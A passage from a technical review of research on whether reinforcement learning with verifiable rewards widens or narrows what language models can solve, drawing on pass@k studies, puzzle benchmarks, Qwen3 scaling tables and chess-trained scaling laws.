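|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

With 18 or more attempts per puzzle, the weaker model solves more puzzles than the stronger one. The stronger model is still the better choice for a single answer. If training turned the weaker model into the stronger one, it would have made the model more reliable on each attempt but reduced the number of puzzles it can solve.

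Yue, Chen and colleagues found curves that cross in this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions that other developers had trained with GRPO. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models passed them on every test as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics questions with images, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned. The study did not include puzzles.

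Lucky guesses could help a base model at large k. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing therefore does not explain the result, and the curves also crossed on programming tasks, where programs must pass a set of tests and are very hard to guess.

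They also argue that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured how predictable each token in the trained model's answers was for the base model. These answers were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical ones. This is weaker evidence, because predictability is averaged over all the tokens, so a few wrong steps in a long answer hardly change it.

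Compounding errors also make these results harder to interpret. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy per step from 95% to 99%, with independent errors. On 100-step puzzles, its success rate per attempt rises from 0.6% to 37%, but the model before training would have solved 78% of them within 256 attempts. On 200-step puzzles, the rate rises from 0.004% to 13%, and the model before training would have solved fewer than 1% within 256 attempts. The same improvement would look like better reliability on the shorter puzzles and a new ability on the longer ones. Whether RLVR appears to teach anything new therefore depends partly on the length of the test problems and the number of attempts allowed.

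Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even at large k. This makes sense, since the distilled model was trained on solutions from a much stronger one. The difference matters for comparisons with chat models because many of the reasoning models in them are distilled.

### Problems gained and problems lost

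Pass@256 falls when a model loses more solved problems than it gains, so a fall can hide some newly solved problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the gains and losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch, and tested it on 976 others.

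Before training, the model failed 265 of the test problems in all 256 attempts. It solved 70 of these at least once after two epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before training, for a net loss of 114.

Some of these changes are noise. A model with a tiny chance of solving a problem may get no correct answers in one set of 256 attempts and one in the next. If the chance has not changed and the two sets contain five correct answers in total, all five will fall in the later set only 3% of the time. A gain with five or more correct answers is therefore fairly convincing. Only 3 of the 38 gains at the end of training were that clear. Of the 152 losses, 32 were on problems the model had solved at least five times before training. Noise alone would produce about as many clear gains as clear losses, so the losses are real,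 but the evidence for new abilities comes from very few problems.

The losses plausibly come from continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. But the training can make the model rely even more on its most common methods and less on methods that other problems need. As training went on, the share of problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

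Chen and colleagues then gave most of the weight to problems with no successes or only one, and dropped those with four or more. Under ordinary GRPO, a group of eight failures gives the model nothing to learn from. Their method instead gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, so training made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for other approaches. The table compares this method with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that they ran on all the problems.

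| Test | Problems | Base, pass@1 | Selective training, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | Selective training, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

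Selective training kept most of the gain in single-answer accuracy and avoided the loss of breadth. It did not clearly add breadth, since pass@256 barely moved on the three larger tests and the gain on AIME was three problems. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found seems to depend on how developers run RLVR, and may be avoidable. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) also raised pass@256 in mathematics without lowering single-answer accuracy. Its method favours model weights for which small changes reduce the reward only slightly.

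### Help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains in mathematics, though their method also used solutions from a teacher model. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 such teacher solutions, then applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

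Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, 538 problems were unsolved at the start. The models learned to solve 226 of these and lost the ability to solve 38 others. Although the average changed little under ordinary RLVR, individual results changed a lot in both directions. For example, Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%, while Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%.

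The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, so these gains can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. A run with the same solutions but without GRPO would have helped to separate the effects of the solutions from those of GRPO.

The starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH500, and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model built on it scored 15.2%, while Yin and colleagues measured a Qwen3 base model half that size at 71.6%. A tight output cap or a strict answer format could explain such low scores. In that case, the models could already find some of the "new" solutions but could not finish or present them properly. The study also lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that model's pass@256 scores imply only 53.

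A much smaller model showed no narrowing. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. During RLVR, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 figures cover only 128 problems, so the rise is about three problems. The earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RLVR, so the study did not measure what the model could do before training. The results are good evidence that RLVR need not reduce the range of easy problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that it widens that range.

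### What repeated sampling can show on puzzles

All of these tests used mathematics, apart from the programming questions in Yue and colleagues' study. Repeating them on puzzles would require some care, because many small puzzles have few possible answers:

| Puzzle | Possible answers | Solved by 64 random guesses | Solved by 256 random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, 3 characters | 8 | 99.98% | about 100% |
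| Knights and knaves, 8 characters | 256 | 22% | 63% |
| Logic grid, 3 houses and 3 attributes | 216 | 26% | 70% |
| Logic grid, 6 houses and 6 attributes | 1.4 × 10^17 | about 0% | about 0% |

In Logic-RL, training raised accuracy on 8-character puzzles from 1% to 67%. If the untrained model had the same 1% chance on every puzzle, it would solve 92% of them within 256 attempts and appear to overtake the trained model. But random guessing would solve 63% in as many attempts, so the comparison would provide little evidence about whether the untrained model could reason through the puzzles. Large grids, hard Sudokus and long lists of Hanoi moves are almost impossible to guess, so even one correct answer in 256 attempts would be strong evidence that the model had some ability before training.

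The puzzle evidence so far is indirect. *SAT-RL* trained Qwen3.5-9B on satisfiability puzzles, which raised its accuracy on the Enigmata puzzles from 33.9% to 59.9%. On AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, *SAT-RL* reports that correct answers rose from 208 to 212 out of 240, while the number of problems solved at least once stayed at 28. The model became slightly more reliable but did not solve more of the problems, though with only two left unsolved it had almost no room to do so. The Enigmata scores count single answers, so the gain there could reflect either greater reliability or an ability to solve more puzzles.

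*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* uses pass@32 as its main measure for this reason. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles improved pass@32 on hard mathematics but hardly changed pass@1. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. However, the pass@32 gain was only six problems, and the reinforcement learning followed SFT on a stronger model's solutions.

Two other puzzle-like experiments suggest when RLVR can extend what a model solves. In one, practice on single steps of invented algebra systems enabled a model to solve longer problems that it previously couldn't. In the other, a small model solved no nine-by-nine Sudoku puzzles until it had imitated worked examples of search. RLVR may therefore help a model solve new problems by making familiar steps more accurate, but the model may have to learn a new search method from examples. This is only a reasonable guess,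 because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

### What thinking models write more often

The reasoning text might show which behaviours make trained models more reliable. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking and non-thinking models from the same families. They collected 15,282 answers from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six tests of logic, mathematics and knowledge, three using text and three using images. GPT-4o then marked which of nine behaviours each answer showed.

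Thinking models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and admitted uncertainty much more often. The researchers also measured how well each behaviour predicted a correct answer by subtracting the accuracy of answers without it from the accuracy of answers with it. Harder questions may prompt both more corrections and more mistakes, which would make correction look less useful than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison between answers to the same question, using eight answers from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems.

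| Behaviour | How often, thinking | How often, non-thinking | Accuracy difference, all text answers | Same question, thinking | Same question, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 | +8 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 | −9 |
| Well-judged confidence | 66% on MATH-500 | 68% on MATH-500 | +80 | +31 | +52 |

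(Ranges run across the six tests. Accuracy differences are in percentage points.)

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours that become more common are not the ones that best predict success. Their pooled figures support this, but the result for confidence is hard to trust. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence fitted its reasoning, which would tend to make it label confidence as misplaced when the answer was wrong. Text answers labelled as having well-judged confidence were right 99.6% of the time, which suggests that the label is close to a measure of correctness. However, GPT-4o gave that label to only 3.4% of text answers that were right by luck, so it was not simply copying the score.

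On the same question, the thinking model's answers were 27 percentage points more likely to be right if they contained a self-correction. For the non-thinking model, the difference was 8 points. This fits the idea that checking explains part of the gap between the two kinds of model, but does not prove it, since a model may correct itself only when it already has the means to find the right answer.

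Thinking models also did better after a mistake on some tests. Among answers in which the judge found at least one failure, thinking models reached the right result 40.8% of the time on MATH-500, and non-thinking models 17.8%. On VisualPuzzles, the test closest to combinatorial puzzles, the figures were 23.0% and 8.4%. On LogiQA2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, non-thinking models did better, with 24.5% against 11.1%. The list of failures includes lucky guesses, which are correct by definition, so some of the recoveries in these figures are luck, which could matter a good deal on a multiple-choice test.

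### Where reasoning goes wrong on three puzzles

When a puzzle has exact rules, a program can check whether a model was right to change course, which labels such as "self-correction" do not show. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, the 24 game (combining four numbers to make 24) and PlanBench, a set of planning problems. A language model turned each step of the reasoning into a standard form, such as "house 5's name is Bob". A program then arranged the steps in a tree and tested whether each one followed from earlier results and whether a correct solution was still reachable.

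In one ZebraLogic answer, the model split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it abandoned the second case, although that case could still have led to the solution. It then restated a deduction from step 68, and at step 90 it contradicted the assumption of the first case. It rejected the first case at step 112, so its switch at step 113 was justified. A program that only looks for words such as "alternatively" would not distinguish this switch from the mistaken one at step 86.

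The model failed differently on each task. On ZebraLogic, it typically followed one long chain of deductions, rederived many results in different cases, and ran out of tokens. In the 24 game, it tried many combinations from the start and often gave an answer that relied on an impossible step, such as using a number that was no longer available. On PlanBench, it wrote a plan with illegal actions and didn't notice them when checking.

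The next table shows how some failures were related to wrong answers across the three tasks. An odds ratio above 1 means that answers with the failure were more likely to be wrong than answers of the same length on the same task without it. The last column gives the typical share of tokens that the model used because of the failure.

| Failure | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Tokens spent as a result |
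|---|---|---|
| Giving an answer that earlier results or the rules contradict | 10.1 | 4.9% |
| Deriving something that does not follow | 2.9 | 2.6% |
| Abandoning an assumption that could still succeed | 1.07 | 20.8% |
| Rejecting such an assumption for a false reason | 0.87 | 37.5% |
| Deriving the same result again | 0.98 | 0.3% |

The result in the top row is partly true by definition, since an answer that breaks the rules is wrong. The row below it is more informative. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of its invalid deductions on every task, and when it rechecked a result without new information, it changed its verdict less than 5% of the time, so much of the checking in these answers did little good. When the model abandoned a promising line of reasoning, it usually came back to it or found another way, so the main effect was wasted tokens.

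Between a sixth and a third of the failed answers contained a complete correct solution, but the model kept searching and usually then gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. The model could solve these puzzles but failed to identify its solution as complete. Stopping more reliably at a correct solution would raise pass@1 without adding any new solutions. Yue and colleagues attribute this kind of gain to RLVR.

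Li and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens on ZebraLogic and the 24 game, so running out of tokens is partly a result of their cap. Four expert readers confirmed 78% of the invalid deductions that the system flagged but only 32% of the abandoned lines of reasoning. The readers may have been wrong about the abandoned lines, since they can seldom tell from the text whether a line could still succeed, while the program can work it out. The study also included no instruction-tuned model, so it describes how a reasoning model fails but cannot show why it beats an instruction-tuned one.

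### Whether the text reflects the computation

A reader of these answers sees an argument, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. In their experiment on 40 kinds of generated task, Yu and colleagues scored how much the answer depended on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model then was to give its eventual answer. Their score is

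CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

where T is the length of the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the eventual answer after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is already 90% sure of its answer before it writes anything and stays 90% sure throughout, the score is zero and the reasoning made no difference. If it becomes sure only at the end, the score is high.

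During RLVR, the score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. It ended close to zero on some tasks, including small Sudokus and futoshiki, a number grid with greater-than signs. On such tasks, the model can write what looks like a deduction after it has in effect settled on an answer. Training with reasoning beat training without it by about 18 points on tasks where the reasoning still mattered or another model could follow it to the answer.

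Theory implies that on long puzzles, the written steps must contribute to solving the puzzle. But the tokens only have to carry information from one forward pass to the next, and their role in the model's computation need not match what a reader takes them to mean.

Examining a model's internal activity can help, though the evidence is still thin. Besides sampling from OLMo-2-1B, Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did equally well at all 13 checkpoints. Another classifier could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer but hardly at all at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model answers but not how it reasons. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model whose accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. A classifier can also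 detect information that the model never uses.

The link between text and answer also depends on what the model learned before RLVR. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where the reasoning had become almost irrelevant to the answer, including the two grid puzzles, and first fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini with the final answers left out. With 64 explanations, the score for reliance on written reasoning after RLVR rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Larger sets of explanations also tended to raise final accuracy, from about 30% with none to as much as 63%.

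## How the gap changes with model size

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides the fullest record of how the gap changes with model size. It gives scores for every Qwen3 model in both thinking and non-thinking mode on two sets of logic puzzles, ZebraLogic and AutoLogi. AutoLogi is a collection of open-ended puzzles whose answers a program checks. The output cap was 32,768 tokens in both modes.

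| Parameters | ZebraLogic, thinking | ZebraLogic, non-thinking | Gap | AutoLogi, thinking | AutoLogi, non-thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 30.3% | 4.2% | 26.1 | 61.6% | 37.4% | 24.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 63.2% | 12.8% | 50.4 | 83.2% | 59.8% | 23.4 |
| 4 billion | 81.0% | 35.2% | 45.8 | 87.9% | 76.3% | 11.6 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 26.7% | 58.1 | 89.1% | 76.5% | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 88.5% | 33.0% | 55.5 | 89.2% | 82.0% | 7.2 |
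| 30 billion (3 active) | 89.5% | 33.2% | 56.3 | 88.7% | 81.5% | 7.2 |
| 32 billion | 88.8% | 29.2% | 59.6 | 87.3% | 78.5% | 8.8 |
| 235 billion (22 active) | 80.3% | 37.7% | 42.6 | 89.0% | 83.3% | 5.7 |

("Active" parameters are the ones that the model uses for each token. The other models use all of theirs.)

On ZebraLogic, the gap more than doubles between the smallest model and the 32-billion-parameter one, then falls by 17 points in the largest. On AutoLogi, it shrinks from 24 points to 6. Both results come from the same models, so changing the puzzles is enough to reverse the trend.

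The ZebraLogic trend is also uneven. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters the gap grows by 12 points, but more than 8 of those come from a fall in the non-thinking score. In the largest model the thinking score falls 8.5 points from that of the 32-billion-parameter model, to slightly below that of the 4-billion-parameter model. This drop is too large to be sampling noise on 1,000 puzzles. The largest model may have run out of tokens more often on big grids, but this is only a guess without the length of each model's answers. Its developers did expect scores to keep rising with outputs longer than 32,000 tokens.

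### How much a ceiling explains

A model that already solves 83% of the puzzles can gain at most 17 points from thinking, so gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. Log-odds allow for this. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does going from 90% to 96.4%. Both therefore count as a gain of 1.10, although the first is 25 points and the second about 6. These are the Qwen3 gaps in log-odds:

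| Parameters | ZebraLogic | AutoLogi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.46 | 1.20 |
| 4 billion | 2.06 | 0.81 |
| 8 billion | 2.73 | 0.92 |
| 14 billion | 2.75 | 0.59 |
| 30 billion (3 active) | 2.84 | 0.58 |
| 32 billion | 2.96 | 0.63 |
| 235 billion (22 active) | 1.91 | 0.48 |

On ZebraLogic, thinking multiplies the odds of success by about 10 in the smallest model, 19 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 7 in the largest. The gap still widens and then narrows when measured in odds, so a ceiling effect does not explain either change.

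On AutoLogi, thinking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest. If the multiple had stayed at 2.7, the largest model would have scored 93.1% with thinking on, 9.8 points above its score with thinking off. The 100% ceiling on scores therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18.5 points by which the gap shrank.

The highest achievable score on AutoLogi may be below 100%, though. From 4 billion parameters upwards, every thinking score lies between 87.3% and 89.2%, which could be because some puzzles are ambiguous or the checker is faulty. If such problems made a tenth of the puzzles impossible to get right, the log-odds gap on the rest would rise with size, from 1.1 in the smallest model to 2.0 in the largest. AutoLogi is therefore weak evidence that larger models benefit less from reasoning.

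Chat models solve most of ZebraLogic's small grids, which make up about a third of the total, but few of the larger ones. Non-thinking scores stay between 27% and 38% for models with 4 billion or more parameters, probably because these models already solve most of the small grids and make little progress on the next size up. On a benchmark with more medium-sized grids, non-thinking scores might rise steadily with model size, and the gap would then change differently.

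### Where the reinforcement learning took place

Only the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models went through their own reinforcement learning, so the first table does not show the effect of reinforcement learning at each size. Training these two models after pretraining took four stages. The developers first applied SFT to long reasoning examples in mathematics, code, logic and science, which an earlier Qwen reasoning model had generated. They then applied GRPO to 3,995 questions with checkable answers, which raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. A second round of SFT mixed thinking and non-thinking answers so that one model could give both. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

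The last two stages made the thinking mode slightly worse on hard problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, a drop the developers accepted in exchange for a more versatile model.

The six other models learned by distillation, first imitating answers that the larger models had written in both modes. Each student then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. The table therefore shows how well distillation works for students of different sizes between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. From 14 to 32 billion, the training method changes as well as the size, yet the thinking score on ZebraLogic rises by only 0.3 points.

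The developers chose distillation after comparing it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from that model, which had already been through the first stage of distillation, and used only mathematics and code data.

| Further training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
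| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced larger gains than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time, although the 1,800 hours for distillation exclude the time spent training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. Pass@64 rose by one problem on each test after distillation and did not change after reinforcement learning. The developers argue that distillation therefore widened the range of problems the model could solve, but the rise is small, and the gains in pass@1 are much more convincing.

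### Ordinary chat models as the baseline

Both Qwen3 modes share the same weights, so training in reasoning can also improve the non-thinking mode, and it probably did here. On AutoLogi, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% without thinking, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model 18 times its size, scored 66.1%. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports a similar effect in mathematics. There, a training method improved Qwen3's non-thinking mode mainly by transferring habits from the thinking mode, rather than through the reference solutions it showed to a copy of the model. The non-thinking mode is therefore stronger on these puzzles than an ordinary chat model, and comparing against it makes the gap look smaller.

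Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models provide a baseline without this problem. Their scores ranged from 3.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 26.6% at 72 billion on ZebraLogic, and from 22.5% to 66.1% on AutoLogi. Their drawback as a baseline is that Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5. The developers describe each Qwen3 base model from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as roughly equal to the next larger Qwen2.5 base model, so the table also gives the gap for pairs with comparable bases. For example, it compares the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with both the 3- and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

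| Qwen3 in thinking mode | ZebraLogic gap: own non-thinking mode | ZebraLogic gap: Qwen2.5, nearest size | ZebraLogic gap: Qwen2.5, comparable base | AutoLogi gap: own non-thinking mode | AutoLogi gap: Qwen2.5, nearest size | AutoLogi gap: Qwen2.5, comparable base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.4 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 23.4 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| 4 billion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 69.0 | 11.6 | 58.0 | 45.0 |
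| 8 billion | 58.1 | 72.8 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 46.2 | 31.7 |
| 14 billion | 55.5 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 7.2 | 31.8 | 23.7 |
| 32 billion | 59.6 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 21.2 |

Against Qwen2.5 models of about the same size, the gap on ZebraLogic no longer widens with model size but peaks at 4 billion parameters and then narrows by 13 points, much as it did between these two families on BeyondBench. When the base models are comparable, the gap stays between 58 and 69 points. On AutoLogi, the gap narrows whichever baseline is used, but it starts out more than twice as large against Qwen2.5.

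The developers' tables also include a score for DeepSeek-V3, which the original ZebraLogic results lacked. It solved 42.1% of the grids, compared with 78.7% for DeepSeek-R1, which shares its base model. The 36.6-point gap between these 671-billion-parameter models is smaller than the 42.5-point gap between R1 and the best chat model in the original results. It is also smaller than the gap within any Qwen3 model except the smallest, even though R1 had trained on Zebra puzzles.

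### Reinforcement learning at different sizes

To see how size changes the effect of reinforcement learning itself, researchers have to apply the same training to models of several sizes. The largest such study used mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share L of held-out problems that each model got wrong, and fitted

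log L = −k(N) log X + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here X is the amount of training data or computation, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level for each model size. k(N) is how quickly errors fall with more training. With k = 0.1, for example, ten times as much training would remove about 21% of errors. As models grow, k rises towards a limit K, reaching half of K when N equals N₀.

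Larger models learned faster from the same number of problems, but the advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. This slowdown is less certain than the general advantage of size, because only one Qwen model had more than 32 billion parameters and the formula assumes that a limit exists. Still, fitting the formula to the smaller models closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results. The formula also fitted Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

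The same training did not help with logic grids. On 200 Zebra puzzles, accuracy fell for the larger models, and Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics may damage other kinds of reasoning. The smaller models may have avoided a drop only because their accuracy was already low. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for example, solves 3.4% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic.

There is much less evidence from training on puzzles. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) compared two ways of calculating advantages by applying RLVR to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The smaller model trained for up to 1,000 steps at a lower learning rate, so the runs do not isolate the effect of size. SynLogic's runs do not isolate it either, because the smaller model trained on easier puzzles. In programming, *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*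 reports that 200 steps of GRPO raised accuracy on unseen problems by 3.7 points in Qwen3-8B and 4.9 in Qwen3-14B, a difference too small to show a trend.

### A scaling law from chess puzzles

The most complete experiment on size uses chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, researchers built every model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The text contained only moves, written with a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

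The researchers then taught the models to reason in moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The researchers merged these continuations into a tree, wrote it out branch by branch, and added the best continuation as the answer. After SFT on 33,000 such examples, they trained the models on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They ran this last stage on 36 combinations of model size (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and pretraining length. The 1-billion-parameter chess model had no reinforcement learning.

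Two results make up the scaling law. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in unseen human games, predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest after the most reinforcement learning. The score also rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computation spent on reinforcement learning increased tenfold. Together these give

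R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

where R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first part is the score after 10²⁰ operations, which the researchers fitted as

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

If better pretraining lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.50, the predicted score after the same reinforcement learning rises from 14% to 24%.

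The second part, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and it depended more on pretraining data than on model size. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to g, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4, depending on which models the researchers included in the fit. A small model with long pretraining can therefore gain as much from reinforcement learning as a larger one with shorter pretraining. Size matters in this law mainly because larger models reach a lower loss.

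The law also suggests how to divide a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, extra pretraining raised pass@1 most. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. More pretraining was often the better use of computation for pass@16. Reinforcement learning barely changed it in the larger models, and sometimes lowered it.

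The researchers tested the law by leaving out all the runs of one size and predicting them from the rest. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the 680-million-parameter model, the only one predicted entirely from smaller models. Using the law for models with billions of parameters would be much riskier. A separate experiment on mathematics found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model as its pretraining grew from 10 to 200 billion tokens. That experiment used only one model size, so it supports the role of pretraining but does not test the role of size.

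A mistake in the setup may also have exaggerated the effect of size. The researchers had meant to adjust the models for texts longer than those in pretraining, but the adjustment was missing from the SFT runs. Adding it raised scores, particularly for smaller models.

### Which moves reinforcement learning promotes

In chess, the researchers could also calculate how likely a model was to play each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. They averaged over 128 samples of reasoning for each position and sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move:

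- The correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- The correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely.

The first kind of change was the most common on easy puzzles, and the other two became more frequent on harder ones. So on harder puzzles, reinforcement learning led the model to play some moves it had rarely played before, but also made it more confident in some of its mistakes. This would explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly changed.

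The second kind of change is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing move probabilities. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model plays three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, squaring turns these into 78%, 20% and 2%. Sharpening preserves the order of the moves, so it cannot make a rare move more likely than a common one. When the researchers fitted the power to the data, it explained only part of the change, and the best value varied widely between positions.

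But a move with a probability just under 5% is not really new to the model. If the probability is 4%, the model has a 93% chance of playing the move at least once in 64 attempts, which fits the evidence from repeated sampling.

After reinforcement learning, the models considered more alternatives in their written reasoning and proposed better moves, but they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

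All 36 reinforcement learning runs used models that reason, so the experiment does not compare reasoning with direct answers after reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, models trained to answer directly had higher pass@1 than those trained to reason, but the larger models had higher pass@16 when they reasoned. Applying reinforcement learning to the direct-answer models too would have shown whether the reasoning models overtake them, and at what size.

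### Reasoning in place of size

On puzzles, long reasoning can make up for a very large difference in size. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 235-billion-parameter model with thinking off by 43 points on ZebraLogic and 5 points on AutoLogi. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking on also beat the larger model on ZebraLogic, by 25 points.

Working longer helps a smaller model on puzzles because the prompt contains everything the model needs to know. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, where working longer cannot supply facts the smaller model never learned, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.9% with thinking and the largest model scored 62.9% without it.

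The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model does not necessarily need less computation than the largest Qwen3, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, 5.5 times as many. The smaller model does less computation only if its answer is less than about 5.5 times as long, and reasoning often makes it longer than that. The smaller model more reliably saves memory.

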